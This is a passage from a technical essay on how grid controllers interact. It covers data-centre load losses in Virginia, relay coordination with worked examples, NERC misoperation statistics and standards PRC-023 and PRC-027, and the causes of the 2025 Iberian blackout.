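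NERC advised utilities to consider possible losses of load when they configure reclosing, but did not prescribe a spacing between attempts. In the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025), the regulator's staff recommended that utilities evaluate new reclosing standards for large customers and work with those customers to adjust the settings at which equipment disconnects from the grid.

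### The losses grew

On 17 February 2025, before those recommendations, a tree struck another 230 kV line in Virginia and data centres again disconnected from the grid. Dominion, the local utility, put the loss at 1,800 MW, and PJM at about 1,500. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, count roughly 40 data centres in that event and about 70 in the one before. The loss was at least as large with far fewer sites, which suggests that the sites were bigger.

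The third event was more than twice the size. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, part of a conductor pulled loose on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a joint overheat. About 3,800 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power, the largest such transfer PJM has experienced. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented the findings with Dominion two weeks later. Dominion's timeline includes these steps:

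| Time | Event | Seconds after the line opened |
|---|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | Line opens, recloses at once and trips again | 0 |
| 07:56:25 | One end recloses and trips | 16 |
| 07:56:30 | The other end recloses and trips | 21 |
| 07:56:33 | First loss of load, 2,970 MW | 24 |
| 07:57:25 | First end makes its last attempt | 76 |
| 07:57:30 | Other end makes its last attempt | 81 |
| 07:57:40 | Second loss of load, 1,099 MW | 91 |

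The two losses add up to 4,069 MW, somewhat more than the total that PJM and Dominion give. Some load may have returned between the two losses, or the estimates may be rough.

Relays and breakers worked as designed and cleared the fault within two or three cycles each time. The reclosing times are almost identical to those of July 2024, so the two lines apparently used the same sequence. A three-in-a-minute counter would have reached its limit after 16 seconds, which makes counters an obvious possible cause, but neither PJM nor Dominion named them in the August findings, which Dominion labelled preliminary. Wharton gives the likely cause as "voltage ride-through performance", which could mean counters or equipment that is too sensitive to a single dip. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, argued that the data centres "are disconnecting too early" for a fault that the grid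 had cleared normally.

The second loss may have had a different cause from the first. According to PJM, the first loss of 2,970 MW raised the voltage, and other data centres then disconnected because it was too high. If so, the data centres were interacting with each other as well as with the line. Each site that disconnects raises the voltage for the rest, and some of those then exceed their upper voltage limits and disconnect too. The timeline can't confirm this, because the second loss also came ten seconds after the last reclosing attempt. Either way, operators had 67 seconds between the two losses.

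The voltage came down after capacitor banks switched off automatically and operators switched on other equipment. PJM reduced generation and corrected the imbalance in nine minutes, within the 30-minute limit. Customers moved their load back to the grid within half an hour. A larger loss of load is possible. According to Dominion, the two main groups of data centres in northern Virginia have drawn up to 4,248 MW and 2,186 MW, though not necessarily at the same time.

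ESIG's *Large Load Disturbance Events* compares these losses to the blackout of August 2003, when power plants with protection settings that were "each rational in isolation" disconnected together. The mechanism is similar, but the consequences so far have been milder, since the data centres kept running on their own power and no other customers lost power.

### What the rules require so far

By spring 2026 NERC had found that most grid companies lacked adequate procedures for connecting data centres and similar loads. Since 2022 it had analysed many losses of such load, none of which planning studies had predicted. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) contains a draft "Level 3" alert, which NERC planned to issue on 4 May and which would be only its third. The draft lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies. Those most relevant to interactions between controllers are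 to collect data centres' actual protection settings, work out how the sites would respond to an ordinary fault, install recorders to capture how they do respond, and run new studies when settings change or a site switches to a different kind of computing.

The draft required grid companies to report their progress by 3 August, but they would face no penalty for ignoring the actions. It placed no duty on data centres, which were not subject to NERC's standards.

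Enforceable rules for computational loads are being developed. FERC's order of 16 July, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), required NERC to file its first standards for these loads by 31 December and to present a plan for more by 1 March 2027. The largest transfer occurred six days after the order. In October, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the proposed rules would cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

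The August drafts would make interaction studies much easier. According to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a summary for the Texas grid operator ERCOT, owners would have to supply the settings that govern tripping, ride-through and recovery, update them at least every 13 months, and document that the model of each site matches the equipment in service. They would also need a process for developing protection settings, and recorders on their circuit breakers.

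But the first set of standards does not say what disturbances a data centre must ride through. Wharton expects a NERC standard to include a ride-through requirement in 2027. A NERC working group has drafted recommendations that start from the existing Texas rules, but there is little experience with those rules yet. In late November Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, wrote that the first facilities built to the Texas standard were about to come online. Cooper, whose company sells to this market, regards these facilities as proof that firm rules can work, which seems premature before they have been through a serious disturbance.

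### How to look for interactions

Engineers can look for the next harmful interaction without waiting for the standards. The Virginia and South Australia events suggest a procedure that would have exposed both interactions beforehand.

Begin with a signal, such as the voltage in one area, and list every controller that reads it, whoever owns it. For each one, write down the threshold at which it acts, its delay, anything it remembers from earlier events, and what resets it. For the July 2024 event, part of the list might look like this:

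| Controller | Acts on | Memory | Return or reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclosing control at each end of the line | A trip of its own line | Attempts made so far | Stops after three attempts |
| Battery UPS | Low voltage for a few milliseconds | None | Automatic, once voltage recovers |
| Rotary UPS | Low voltage | None | Usually by hand |
| Disturbance counter | Typically three dips | Dips in the past minute | By hand |

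The reclosing control belongs on the list because it changes the data centres' voltage, even though it doesn't read that voltage. The memory column shows the interaction most clearly. Two of the controllers keep a count, and each reclosing attempt by one adds to the other's count. To cover the July 2026 event, the list would also need to include the controls that respond to high voltage, at the data centres and on the capacitor banks.

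The next step is to obtain the real settings. Typical values can show that an interaction is possible, but a particular site's settings may be very different. In slides that NERC (2026) collected from a technical conference, the manufacturer Schneider Electric suggests typical values for modelling one of its UPS systems. After a dip, the unit waits one second and then returns its load to the grid at 10 per cent of its full power per second. This rate can be set anywhere from 100 per cent per second down to a third of one per cent. At the typical rate, a fully loaded unit would have returned all its load about four seconds before the third dip in July 2024. At the slowest rate, it would have returned only about five per cent by the third dip and would have needed five minutes to return it all.

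Owners may be reluctant to share their settings, and some may not know them because a supplier chose them. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Load Loss*, nevertheless said the goal was to understand how "all facilities" respond. In a small area, a few sites with unknown settings can account for most of the load that could be lost.

Once the settings are known, the next step is to simulate the controllers together over minutes, not only for the fraction of a second that a fault lasts. The simulation should cover whole sequences, including every reclosing attempt, and recalculate voltage after each group of customers or generators disconnects. A study of one dip would have missed the effect of the counters, and a study that held voltage fixed would have missed the second wave of July 2026, if PJM's explanation is right. Varying the number and spacing of the dips until something disconnects also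 helps show which sequences are dangerous.

Finally, small unexplained trips are worth investigating. When a device disconnects and nobody can say why, either a controller is missing from the list or one of its settings is wrong, and it is much better to find out while the loss is small. The July 2024 loss caused no serious trouble and could easily have been ignored, but two years later a loss more than twice as large followed a nearly identical series of reclosing attempts. In that July 2026 event, one data centre fed current back into the fault three times, which a good model of the site should reproduce.

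The owner of a device may have no reason to report such a trip. A commentary in POWER Magazine points out that a data centre's own log would not record the grid's difficulties as a problem. The computers stayed on, so the equipment worked as the owner intended. Someone responsible for the whole grid therefore has to collect and compare the records.

### What interaction studies miss

Even a careful study covers only the controllers the researchers know about. The market operator did not know about the South Australian counters, so even an otherwise perfect simulation would have shown the wind farms riding through the storm. Equipment can also behave differently from its recorded settings, as in April 2025, when some generators in Spain did not control voltage as they should have.

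Field tests help with this, but they tend to use small disturbances. NERC's draft alert suggests changing the voltage at a new data centre by at least 10 per cent, if possible, with the computers installed and running. In July 2024 the voltage fell six times, by 60 to 75 per cent each time. A site could pass the test without its UPS switching to batteries or its counter reaching three.

Studies also go out of date. An owner can change a counter with a software update in an afternoon, while the proposed standards would allow up to 13 months between routine data updates. The draft rules require an earlier update after certain changes, but the owner first has to recognise that a change matters to anyone else.

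Testers cannot try every combination of controller settings. Even ten controllers with two possible settings each give 1,024 combinations, and varying the timing of the faults adds more cases. People add further uncertainty, since a site manager who has just been through two voltage dips may switch the load to backup power by hand. The method also relies on controllers following fixed rules, so it is not enough for testing groups of AI agents.

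Planners can partly protect themselves by also calculating whether the grid would survive if every data centre in an area disconnected at the same moment, for whatever reason. For the largest group in northern Virginia, that would mean a sudden loss of about 4,250 MW. NERC's working group has proposed a standard that would require studies of such clustered losses, and of what happens when the load comes back. Engineers can't use these studies to work out which setting to change, but the results don't depend on having found every counter. If the grid would not survive the loss, planners must limit how much load can disconnect at once.

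## Setting trip limits so that the right device acts first

Once a study has shown how controllers interact, someone still has to choose their settings. Power engineers have long done this for protective relays, a practice called relay coordination. They choose limits and delays so that the relay nearest a fault acts first and the others wait.

### Pickup current, time multiplier and margin

A substation can supply several feeders, the lines that carry power to customers. Each feeder has its own relay and circuit breaker, and another relay and breaker protect the common supply behind them. Engineers call the feeder's relay "downstream", because it is farther from the source, and the relay on the common supply "upstream". A short circuit on one feeder draws a large current through both that feeder and the common supply. If only the downstream relay trips, the outage is limited to that feeder's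 customers, whereas tripping the upstream relay cuts power to customers on every feeder.

The current is much the same at both relays, so its size does not show which one should act. Engineers separate the two relays by time instead, using these quantities:

- The **pickup current** (Is) is the level above which a relay starts timing. It has to be higher than the heaviest normal load and lower than the weakest fault.
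- The **time multiplier setting** (TMS) lengthens or shortens the relay's delay by the same proportion at every current.
- The **margin** is the difference between the two relays' trip times for the same fault. It is often about 0.3 seconds, which covers the time the downstream breaker takes to interrupt the current, timing errors in both relays and a safety allowance.

Larger currents do damage faster, so the delay usually gets shorter as the current I rises. A common rule is the "standard inverse" curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which gives the trip time t in seconds:

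t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I / Is)^0.02 − 1)

### A worked example

Suppose the largest fault current that can flow through both relays is 2,000 amperes (A). The downstream relay has a pickup of 200 A and a TMS of 0.10. The fault current is ten times the pickup, and 10^0.02 is 1.0471, so

t = 0.10 × 0.14 / 0.0471 = 0.30 seconds

The upstream relay carries the load of several feeders, so its pickup is higher, at 400 A. The fault current is five times that, and 5^0.02 is 1.0327. The relay's trip time is therefore TMS × 0.14 / 0.0327, or 4.28 × TMS. It must trip at 0.60 seconds, which is 0.3 seconds after the downstream relay, so its TMS should be 0.60 / 4.28, or about 0.14.

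Suppose another engineer lowers the upstream TMS to 0.08, perhaps to protect a transformer more quickly. The upstream relay now trips at 0.34 seconds, and the margin falls to about 0.05 seconds. The downstream relay still sends its trip signal first, but its breaker needs a few cycles to interrupt the current, and three cycles at 60 Hz take 0.05 seconds. The upstream relay may finish timing before the current stops. If it does, both relays trip, and customers on healthy feeders lose power. Testing the upstream relay by itself would not reveal the problem, because it would work properly and trip faster than before.

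The margin also depends on the size of the fault:

| Fault current | Downstream trip | Upstream trip, TMS 0.14 | Margin | Upstream trip, TMS 0.08 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 A | 0.43 s | 1.06 s | 0.63 s | 0.61 s | 0.18 s |
| 2,000 A | 0.30 s | 0.60 s | 0.30 s | 0.34 s | 0.05 s |
| 4,000 A | 0.23 s | 0.42 s | 0.19 s | 0.24 s | 0.01 s |

A check at 1,000 A would understate the problem with the bad setting, making its margin look merely tight. Engineers therefore calculate the margin at the highest fault current they expect. They also need the lowest expected fault current, to make sure the relays detect weak faults. *UFC 3-520-01*, a US military design manual, calls for calculations with both maximum and minimum generation. According to the manual, a short circuit to ground can draw anywhere from 25 to 125 per cent of the current of a fault across all three phases. The manual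 treats ground-fault relays in a separate coordination study.

Each extra layer of protection adds delay. With five relays in a row and 0.3 seconds between neighbours, the relay nearest the source would take 1.5 seconds to respond to a current that the last relay clears in 0.3. Yet faults near the source are usually the most powerful. This is one reason transmission lines use distance relays and communication channels, which help locate the fault, instead of relying on delay alone. Even so, the delays on a distance relay's zones 2 and 3 serve the same purpose as the 0.3-second margin in this example.

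### Dependability and security

Engineers judge a relay by its dependability, meaning that it always trips when it should, and its security, meaning that it never trips when it shouldn't. Most adjustments improve one and worsen the other. For example, a lower pickup current lets the relay detect weaker faults but makes it more likely to trip on a heavy load.

Owners can shift the balance by installing more relays. Suppose that a relay misses one fault in a hundred, that it trips wrongly on one in a hundred of the occasions when it should stay closed, and that the relays' errors are independent:

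| Arrangement | Chance of missing a fault | Chance of a wrong trip |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, majority decides | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The majority vote looks best, but it needs more equipment, and the figures assume that relays fail independently. If an engineer has given all three relays the same wrong setting, they will make the same error and the vote won't correct it. Wrong settings are a leading cause of relay errors, so the real benefit of voting is smaller than the table suggests.

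Grid owners have generally favoured dependability, because a missed fault can destroy a transformer, whereas under the N-1 criterion the grid should survive the loss of one healthy line. Engineers call an error by a protection system a misoperation. ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional bodies under NERC, includes failures to operate, late operations and unnecessary operations in its *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). As that preference would suggest, unnecessary trips are by far the largest category, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, which covers the western grid, lists 53 misoperations in the last three months of 2025. Only six were failures to trip or slow trips, about one for every 200 times that protection systems operated.

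Some of this imbalance would exist whatever owners preferred, because a relay spends nearly all its time with no fault to clear and so has many more chances to trip wrongly than to miss a fault. But when the grid is already short of lines, the preference can do harm, because an unnecessary trip that would otherwise be harmless can overload the neighbouring lines. Some engineers have therefore proposed letting any one relay trip a line under ordinary conditions and requiring a majority to agree when the grid is under stress.

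### Hidden failures

Some defects have no effect until something else goes wrong nearby. In the 1990s, the engineers Arun Phadke and James Thorp, with Tamronglak and other colleagues, called these defects hidden failures and studied how they spread blackouts.

For example, a line may have a relay at each end, A and B, with a communication channel between them. When a fault occurs beyond A, the measurements at A may not show whether it is on the line or just past B. Engineers can set A to trip quickly unless B sends a blocking signal to indicate that the fault is on the next line. If B's transmitter breaks, the failure has no effect until a fault occurs on the next line, such as from a lightning strike. That line's relays then disconnect it correctly, but A receives no blocking signal and disconnects its own healthy line too, so the operators lose two lines when they had prepared to lose only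 one.

The relay that wrongly disconnected a second line in Idaho on 2 July 1996 seems to fit this description, since it acted when the line beside it had a fault.

Hidden failures matter even though they are rare, because one fault disturbs the current and voltage at many relays at once. If 20 relays respond to a fault, and each has a one per cent chance of a defect that the fault would expose, the chance that at least one trips wrongly is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent.

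Testing finds some of these defects if it covers the whole scheme. A technician who tests only relay A will not discover that B's transmitter has failed. Modern digital relays monitor their own hardware and channels, which helps with broken parts, but a wrong setting is harder to detect because it is still a valid number. The TMS of 0.08 in the example would cause no trouble until a feeder had a fault, possibly years after the change.

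### How often relays misoperate

Protection systems across North America operated 19,370 times in 2024, with 1,085 misoperations, according to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025). The misoperation rate was 5.6 per cent, down from 6.4 per cent in 2020.

Incorrect settings and relay failures were the most common causes of the 2024 misoperations, with incorrect settings accounting for 26 per cent. Errors that staff left behind after working on equipment caused another nine per cent, design errors four per cent, and errors in the relays' logic four per cent. In total, NERC attributes 43 per cent of the misoperations to human performance.

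Misoperation rates vary by region. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives a rate of 4.55 per cent for the western grid, the lowest in five years, with incorrect settings causing 41 per cent of misoperations and relay failures 14 per cent. MRO's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) gives a 2025 rate of 6.3 per cent for its region, which covers much of the central United States and two Canadian provinces. Human error caused about half of that region's misoperations in the summer of 2025, and equipment failures caused just over a third.

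The north-east had the highest misoperation rate in 2024, at 12.3 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent over the previous four years. A small part of the increase came from a drop in the total number of operations. About half of the region's misoperations happen when there is no fault, so they don't become rarer when faults do. A utility that trims its trees well will have fewer faults and therefore fewer correct operations, so its misoperation rate can rise even if its relays work as well as before. If the north-east had had its usual number of misoperations in 2024, the drop in operations would have raised the rate only to about 9.1 per cent, so most of the increase came from additional misoperations. NERC partly attributes the increase to flooding, a change in one company's reporting, more errors by generator owners, and equipment that misoperated again before its owner had finished correcting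 the first problem.

Misoperations are much more common in serious events than in everyday operation. They occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission events that met NERC's criteria for analysis in 2024, and in 46 of 70 the year before. The way NERC selects events is one reason these counts can't establish that misoperations caused more than half of them. MRO describes one category as unexpected outages "contrary to design" that remove three or more facilities after a common disturbance. A disturbance is much less likely to qualify if every relay works as designed. Still, Oak Ridge says misoperations have historically made most cascading outages worse, as one would expect if stress exposes hidden failures.

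Better preparation of relay settings may be reducing the errors. In the south-east, a task force began sorting human errors into finer categories, and members compared how they prepare settings. Misoperations from human error fell by 34 per cent there in 2024, the largest drop of any region, though NERC considers it too early to credit the task force. The rates are also of little use to a protection engineer, because they don't show how each error arose. In July 2026, NERC was planning to publish a first annual report on the details of misoperations by the end of the year (NERC, 2026).

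### PRC-023: how much load a relay must tolerate

These statistics leave out an important kind of harmful trip, in which a relay operates as its owner set it but the setting is the problem. The zone 3 relays that spread the 2003 blackout tripped this way. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* listed the effects of these relays among the matters that needed more investigation. This eventually led to PRC-023, a mandatory standard on relay loadability, which is the amount of load a line can carry before its relay trips it.

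The standard was in its sixth version in February 2026, when *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Hargrave, 2026) listed guidance for applying it. An owner may choose among 13 criteria for each end of a line. Under the first, the relay must not operate at or below 150 per cent of the line's thermal rating, as NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings* (2023) explains. The rating used is normally the one for about four hours of loading. The owner must check this at 85 per cent of normal voltage, with the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees, or a twelfth of a cycle. Those conditions represent a heavily loaded grid with low voltage and a large flow of reactive power.

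For a 345 kV line rated at 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA), the calculation is:

- Rated current: 1,000,000,000 / (√3 × 345,000) = 1,673 A
- 150 per cent of that: 2,510 A
- Voltage to ground at 85 per cent: 0.85 × 345,000 / √3 = 169,300 volts
- Apparent impedance: 169,300 / 2,510 = 67 ohms

The relay's reach at 30 degrees must therefore be less than 67 ohms. At normal voltage, the current would have to rise to 176 per cent of the rating to produce the same impedance.

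The angle matters because it lets a relay tolerate load and still detect distant faults. Many distance relays have a circular tripping zone, with a reach that depends on the angle φ between voltage and current:

reach at φ = longest reach × cos(θ − φ)

Here θ is the angle at which the relay's reach is longest. Engineers set it close to the angle of a short circuit on the line. If θ is 80 degrees, a relay that reaches 100 ohms at that angle reaches only 64 ohms at 30 degrees, and it passes the test.

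A relay's reach in ohms therefore means little without the angle at which it applies. After the blackout, the maintainer of the Michigan relays cut their setting from 88 ohms to 55. On a 1,000 MVA line, the old setting would have failed PRC-023's loadability test if the 88 ohms applied at 30 degrees. If they applied at 80 degrees, the reach at 30 degrees was about 57 ohms and the old setting would have passed. The test concerns how far a relay reaches, so it would not by itself have corrected the lack of any intentional delay on those relays.

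The test is also only as reliable as the rating it uses. FirstEnergy's limit of 1,310 MVA for Sammis-Star gives a maximum reach of 51 ohms under the PRC-023 formula, while the 1,076 MVA that its neighbours used gives 63 ohms. The apparent impedance just before the trip was roughly 64 ohms. With the lower rating, a relay set to the maximum reach would have been about one ohm from tripping even if the current lagged the voltage by only 30 degrees, and a larger lag would have brought it closer to tripping.

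Sometimes an owner can't protect a line properly and also let it carry 150 per cent of its rating. Some of the other criteria allow a lower trip limit in such cases, but the owner must then use the resulting capability as the line's official rating and get the agreement of the planners and operators who rely on it. Operators therefore know about the limit, which they didn't in 1965.

### PRC-027: keeping the settings coordinated

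Relays can lose their coordination even if no one changes their settings, because the fault current can change. A new power station nearby raises it, and replacing conventional generators with inverters tends to lower it. In the feeder example, if the largest fault current rose from 2,000 to 4,000 A, the margin would shrink from 0.30 to 0.19 seconds.

A second standard, PRC-027, is meant to ensure that protection systems "operate in the intended sequence during Faults" (quoted in ReliabilityFirst, 2021). It addresses two risks. An owner may introduce new settings that don't work with the old ones, and fault currents may change so that existing settings no longer work together.

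Texas RE's *Protection System Standards* (2024) describes two ways for an owner to account for changing fault currents. The owner can repeat the full coordination study at least once every six calendar years, or it can compare present fault currents with a recorded baseline at least that often and repeat the study only where they differ by 15 per cent or more. NERC's *PRC-027-1* lets an owner without a baseline create one by carrying out a coordination study.

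Fifteen per cent is a reasonable threshold for a pair of relays that starts with a full margin. In the example, an increase from 2,000 to 2,300 A reduces the margin from 0.30 to 0.27 seconds, which should still be enough. Comparing against a fixed baseline also catches gradual change, since three successive increases of five per cent add up to nearly 16 per cent. The interval between checks is a weaker point, because a large power station could open a year after one check and the standard's periodic review might not pick up the effect for another five years.

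The 15 per cent test also can't detect an error that was there from the start. If the upstream relay had a TMS of 0.08 when the owner recorded the baseline, the margin would already be 0.05 seconds, and the test wouldn't reveal this as long as the fault current stayed constant. Owners have to catch such errors before they apply the settings. Texas RE recommends peer review and automated checking programs, and advises owners to mark both the settings they changed and any others the change affects.

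### Who is responsible for the whole set

Whether a relay's limit is right depends on other numbers, which different people often control. In 1999 FirstEnergy lowered its minimum operating voltage for the area around Cleveland and Akron. According to NERC, it disclosed the change in a regulatory filing and nobody challenged it. Lower voltage reduces apparent impedance, so the change brought the area's distance relays closer to tripping under load. NERC found that companies in the region had studied their systems in "silos" and didn't always understand the assumptions behind their neighbours' results.

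PRC-027 improves on this where two companies' equipment meets. An owner must send its proposed settings to the other company, and the two must address any coordination problem before the settings go into service. But each check involves only two companies, and no organisation has to hold all of a region's settings or check them together. The standard also covers only certain protection functions that respond to faults on the main grid. It does not cover the counters that disconnected Virginia's data centres, although they responded to such faults.

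Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the whole set of limits and delays. That person needs to keep a current record of them, have the authority to refuse a change that harms a neighbour, and check them again when the system changes. The same is true of layered limits for AI agents, where one team may choose the time-outs and another the number of retries. NERC lists interactions that nobody had considered and slow responses to known problems among the five most common human and organisational causes of grid events between 2020 and 2024. A record of the settings would help with the interactions, but it would help with the slow responses only if the person who kept it could also make the owners act.

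A drawback of putting one organisation in charge is that it can repeat the same mistake everywhere. Several Michigan relays had the same kind of overlong reach in 2003. A consistent rule makes settings easier to coordinate, but if the rule is wrong, every relay that follows it will trip too early on the same hot afternoon. Whoever checks the settings should therefore test them against measured loads and fault currents, as well as confirming that they follow the rule.

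## Choosing which actions to automate and which to leave to people

Relay coordination sets when each controller should act, but someone must first decide whether to automate an action or leave it to a person. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, relied on people to connect most of the equipment that lowers voltage. On 28 April 2025, they had about a minute to connect it and couldn't finish in time, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

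The blackout of 28 April 2025 affected more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Power plants disconnected because voltage was too high, whereas in earlier cascades overloaded lines had tripped one after another.

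### How damping the oscillations raised the voltage

Generators in different parts of a large grid can alternately speed up and slow down relative to one another, making power surge back and forth between them. If these oscillations grow, they can split the grid.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's final report, describes two power oscillations in the half hour before the collapse. The panel traced the first, at 0.63 Hz from 12:03 to 12:08, to unstable inverters in southern Spain. The second, at 0.2 Hz from 12:19 to 12:22, was a well-known pattern in which large areas of Europe swing against each other. Spanish and French operators reduced Spain's exports and reconnected lines within Spain, and the oscillations died down.

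Both measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and the operators had reduced the load on some lines and added others. By 12:32 voltage on the 400 kV grid had settled below 420 kV, within limits, but less equipment was available to hold it there. In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) names overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability as the direct cause of the blackout.

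### From the first rise in voltage to separation

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
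| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

Only 24 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the separation from France. More than four-fifths of the generation lost in those three events disconnected within about two seconds.

The official incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, which is too long to register the overvoltage that blacked out two countries. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026) reproduces a passage of the final report showing that voltage in Spain stayed above 110 per cent of its nominal value for 16 seconds, so it did not count as a violation.

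### Why each disconnection raised the voltage further

Many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, which lowers voltage. When a plant tripped, it stopped absorbing, so voltage rose at the remaining plants and exceeded some of their limits.

The rules for renewable plants made this worse. Spain required them to run at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power Q stays in a constant ratio to their active power P, whatever the voltage:

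Q = P × tan(arccos(power factor))

The required power factor was between 0.98 and 1, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI, a US research institute, wrote the review before the panel's final report came out, and two of Spain's large generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for it. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of active power. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, so their absorption fell by up to 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) when the grid needed more. A plant that controlled voltage would have absorbed more as the voltage rose. EPRI notes that almost all other grids with many renewable plants gave up fixed power factor ten to twenty years ago.

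Spain's rules also left little margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. The 400 kV grid could operate at up to 435 kV, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Portugal's operating limit was 420 kV.

Some plants did not stay connected even that long. The panel found overvoltage relays set below the required thresholds, and others that tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. Some relays measured voltage at a different point from where the grid limits applied. Many solar and wind farms share a transformer that steps the voltage down from 400 to 220 kV. A tap changer adjusts the transformer's ratio when the voltage drifts, but typically waits 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment. At some locations, the voltage on the 400 kV side rose by more than 15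 kV in 30 seconds. The voltage on the 220 kV side could therefore rise too far while the 400 kV side was still within limits, and EPRI considers this the most likely reason for the first large trip.

Operators could not see or control most rooftop solar systems. Data from inverter manufacturers show that many of these systems disconnected as the voltage rose. To the transmission operators, this looked like an increase of about 317 MW in demand from local networks. According to ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the change in flows reduced the load on some transmission lines, which raised the voltage again.

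Automatic load shedding did not stop the collapse, although it worked as designed. It responds to low frequency, and frequency fell only after high voltage had disconnected the generators. Cutting off customers also unloads lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, so it tends to push voltage up. EPRI thinks the load shedding may have made the overvoltage worse.

### The reactors that operators could not connect in time

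A shunt reactor is a large coil that lowers the voltage around it by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service. Operators had disconnected some of the other reactors minutes earlier to raise the voltage, which the oscillations had pulled down. Reconnecting one required someone to notice the voltage rising, choose a reactor and send the command.

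EPRI's counts give a rough idea of how fast operators could have acted. In one ten-minute period that day, they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed the voltage target of a direct-current link twice, which is 24 actions, or one every 25 seconds. At that pace, a control room that recognised the problem at 12:32:00 could have connected two reactors before the Granada trip and a third before the losses near Badajoz. Operators might have worked faster in an emergency, but recognising the emergency would also have taken time, because the voltage was still normal when it began to rise.

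Operators were managing voltage that morning with more than a hundred manual switching actions, including six on a single reactor in the south within three hours. EPRI warns that so much switching can impair operators' understanding of the grid. The software that checks what would happen if something failed typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so after 24 changes in ten minutes, its latest results may be out of date.

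Operators had about a minute to connect a reactor, but hours to start another power plant. On 22 April, voltage in the south-west had jumped by about 20 kV in less than two minutes. On the evening of 27 April, a power station that Red Eléctrica had scheduled to control voltage there became unavailable, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. At about 10:30 the next day, the day of the blackout, voltage moved by some 45 kV in five minutes, and some large customers' equipment disconnected. EPRI asks why operators did not bring hydroelectric plants back online, since these start quickly and many of them can control voltage.

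The panel wants grid operators to stop relying on manual switching of reactors. Its recommendations are voluntary, and summaries differ on how strongly it recommends this change. Power Magazine reports that the panel called for automatic control, while Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports only that operators should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach.

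The French grid operator already switches about half of its reactors and capacitors automatically. In Sweden in 2022, a short circuit lasted seven seconds, and 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession. Voltage briefly went too low and too high, but the grid did not collapse and no customers lost power. At the Spanish operators' pace of 25 seconds an action, 35 actions would have taken almost 15 minutes.

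### Who was supposed to control the voltage

Red Eléctrica and the generating companies still disagree about who was at fault. In a press release on the final report, Red Eléctrica (2026) insisted it "did not fail". It blamed at least nine incorrect disconnections, and conventional power stations that absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. It also cited simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen if those stations absorbed more reactive power. In an earlier account, Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that reactors can't make up for missing voltage control by generators, because reactors do not adjust continuously.

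The generating companies blame the operator's planning. A study for their association, aelec, concluded that Red Eléctrica had too little capacity available to absorb reactive power and managed the grid badly, as Strategic Energy (2025) reported. In June 2026 the association's president was still complaining that Red Eléctrica had run the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of conventional generation and had ignored repeated warnings, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The Spanish government's investigation faulted both Red Eléctrica and the generating companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). The panel did not assign liability.

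The simulations support Red Eléctrica's claim that more absorption would have prevented the blackout. They don't show whether the shortfall arose because the scheduled stations underperformed or because Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few. Red Eléctrica also points out that the N-1 criterion requires a grid to survive one failure, while nine plants disconnected. This argument is weaker because the plants were responding to the same rise in voltage, so one cause could produce all nine disconnections, as with the trees in Ohio.

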